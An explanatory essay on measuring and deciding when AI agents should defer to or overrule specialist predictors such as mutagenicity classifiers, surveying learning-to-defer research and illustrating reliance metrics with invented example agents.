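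When the specialist is software, verified answers are scarcer than predictions. A developer can run a mutagenicity classifier on a million molecules, but checking each prediction takes an Ames test. The record of the classifier's accuracy also goes out of date, because its error rate changes when a project moves to a new family of molecules or the vendor releases a new version. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses a similar problem with human experts, who get tired, by letting the deferral decision depend on the expert's recent results.

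The approach is only beginning to reach language models that use specialists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) suggests that language models could pass uncertain predictions to specialised models, but leaves for future work the question of how to handle specialists not seen in training. In *Adapting While Learning*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) had already trained a small Llama model to answer easy scientific questions directly and call tools for hard ones. Some of the tools were specialist predictors of climate and epidemics. The trained model chose correctly between answering and calling a tool about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for both GPT-4o and random guessing. It answered 66.2% of questions correctly, compared with 59.5% for the untrained model when it had to use the tools every time. But the researchers used the same predictors to generate the reference answers to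 the climate and epidemic questions, so those tools could never be marked wrong, and the training did not teach the model when to distrust a tool.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that models trained to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code often trusted their tools too little. In 40% to 60% of wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. The researchers measured the model's confidence while it wrote the code, then inserted an instruction to accept the result if confidence was above a threshold, or to think again if it was below. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points. Because the model wrote the code itself, its confidence is some evidence of whether the output is right. If the tool were a toxicity classifier, the same check might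 catch a mistyped chemical structure, but it would miss a wrong prediction for a correctly typed one.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a controller to weigh mistakes by how serious they are. At 1,036 points in simulated tasks, they copied the environment and tried every permitted kind of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. They scored each of the 3,115 outcomes by its success, minus penalties for effort and for unauthorised irreversible actions. The controller then steered an agent whose own parameters stayed fixed, and raised its score by up to 0.0575 on the benchmark's overall scale. Drug projects don't need to try every action, because one sound laboratory result shows how following the classifier and overruling it would each have scored.

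### Measuring deference

A developer can measure an agent's deference by sorting its past cases by whether the specialist was right and whether the agent followed it. The table does this for two invented agents that both answered the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The specialist alone is right on 85 of them, and each agent alone is right on 70.

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
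| Agent A follows | 82 | 8 |
| Agent A overrules | 3 | 7 |
| Agent B follows | 77 | 13 |
| Agent B overrules | 8 | 2 |

Both agents agree with the specialist 90% of the time, but they differ in how often they are right when they overrule it: 7 times out of 10 for Agent A and 2 out of 10 for Agent B. The combined score counts the cases where the agent follows a right answer or overrules a wrong one. Agent A scores 89, which is higher than either the specialist or the agent alone. Agent B scores 79, so its users would do better to use the specialist's output directly.

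Real agents show the same problem with agreement rates. When Wang and Vemuri repeated their experiment on Wikipedia articles, the agent's answer matched its citation network's 100% of the time on articles that linked mostly to others on the same subject, and 98% of the time on articles that linked mostly to other subjects. Copying the network worked well for the first group, where the network was right 96% of the time. In the second group the network was right 25% of the time, while an agent that looked up the subjects of linked articles was right 38% of the time.

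Agreement also fails to show whether the specialist influenced the agent at all. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this point about people, who may agree with an AI system simply because they had already reached the same answer. The agent's recorded estimate solves this. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sorts cases by the first answer, the advice and the final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) computes two rates from such cases:

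- a, the share of cases in which the agent switched to the specialist's answer, among those where the agent was wrong at first and the specialist was right;
- b, the share of cases in which the agent kept its own answer, among those where the agent was right at first and the specialist was wrong.

The second rate is 1 minus displacement. An agent that copies everything has a = 1 and b = 0, and one that ignores the specialist has a = 0 and b = 1. In the example of 100 questions, the agent and the specialist are both right on 60, only the specialist on 25 and only the agent on 10. If the agent never changes an answer that the specialist shares, its combined score is

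60 + 25a + 10b.

Copying the specialist gives 85. The agent improves on this only if b is greater than 2.5(1 − a), where a is the share of the specialist's useful corrections it accepts and b is the share of its own right answers it keeps when the specialist is wrong. For example, an agent that accepts 90% of the useful corrections must keep more than a quarter of those right answers. Agent A has a = 0.88 and b = 0.70, so it improves on copying.

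*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose points: it can follow advice too often or too rarely, or it can fail to tell good advice from bad. Agents A and B overrule the advice equally often, so the ten-point gap between them comes entirely from how well they tell good advice from bad. An agent that follows advice too often may need a different threshold, while one that overrules it in the wrong cases needs better information.

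A combined score means little without the separate scores of the model and the tool. In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy* (2026), five language models tried to match molecules to receptors, first unaided and then with evidence from a tool. Four scored between 0.138 and 0.435 alone, and each scored exactly 0.559 with the tool, which suggests that they copied it. Gemini rose only from 0.372 to 0.455, so it probably lost about 0.10 by departing from the tool. On a task about mixtures of odours, however, Gemini's score fell from 0.190 to 0.149 with the tool, while the other four models improved.

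Developers can test agents on pairs of cases, as Liu and colleagues do in AgentAbstain. For a classifier, each pair would contain a molecule it gets right and a similar one it gets wrong, and the agent would score only if it followed the classifier on the first and overruled it on the second. Always following and always overruling would both score 0%, and a random policy would score at most 25%. This test makes the classifier's errors as common as its correct answers, which inflates the score of an agent that overrules too often, so the developer still needs the combined score on the real mix of molecules.

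The score should also come from several runs. In a single run, Wang and Vemuri's rule for choosing between answers seemed to add seven points overall, but over five runs it slightly lowered the score.

These measures count answers, so they miss an agent whose answers are right but whose credences are wrong, which the Brier score can detect. In the running example, the molecule is inside the domain and the agent's credence of 0.30 is based on a test of a related compound. For molecules like this, the agent's own credence has an expected Brier score of 0.210. Copying the probability that the classifier's record supports gives 0.110, and combining that probability with the agent's credence gives 0.097.

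### When simply following the specialist is better

Those three scores support the main objection to the procedure, which is that it takes more work than copying and gains little. The procedure needs test cases, records of past estimates and somebody to keep them up to date. Copying gets 88% of the improvement from 0.210 to 0.097, even though the agent has useful information that the classifier lacks. The remaining 12% changes no decision at either of the thresholds above. After a flag, copying gives 0.59 and combining gives 0.78, so the project drops the molecule either way. After a clearance, they give 0.03 and 0.07, so the project keeps it.

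The extra work is useful when the threshold falls between the two answers. Suppose the compound is so promising that wrongly dropping it would be twice as bad as wrongly advancing it. The threshold is then 0.67, so copying would keep the compound and combining would drop it.

The procedure can also help when the agent has strong evidence against the verdict, but only if that evidence is real often enough. Suppose the agent gives each of 1,000 molecules a 0.02 credence of being a mutagen. If those estimates reflect real knowledge, the classifier flags 98 harmless molecules and 17 mutagens. If the agent made them up and the molecules are no different from ordinary ones, the classifier flags 86 harmless molecules and 122 mutagens. Overruling the classifier and keeping the flagged molecules avoids a net 81 mistakes in the first case and adds about 37 in the second. If both kinds of mistake are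 equally bad, overruling the classifier is better than following it when more than about 31% of these low estimates reflect real knowledge. If advancing a mutagen is four times as bad as discarding a harmless molecule, more than 93% must do so.

Few developers have the records to show that their agent meets the higher standard. Until they do, an agent should follow the specialist on inputs inside the specialist's domain if it works from the same structure as the classifier, or if mistakes in one direction are especially serious. The developer should first run a short trial to confirm that the specialist is the better predictor. Such a trial would have saved the astronomy agents 28 points. After that, the easiest step to keep is having the agent write down its own estimate before it calls the specialist. A quick estimate is enough, because Busch and colleagues found that asking for more reasoning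 barely changed the accuracy of such estimates. Without these estimates, nobody can work out later whether the agent's judgment should have been given more weight.
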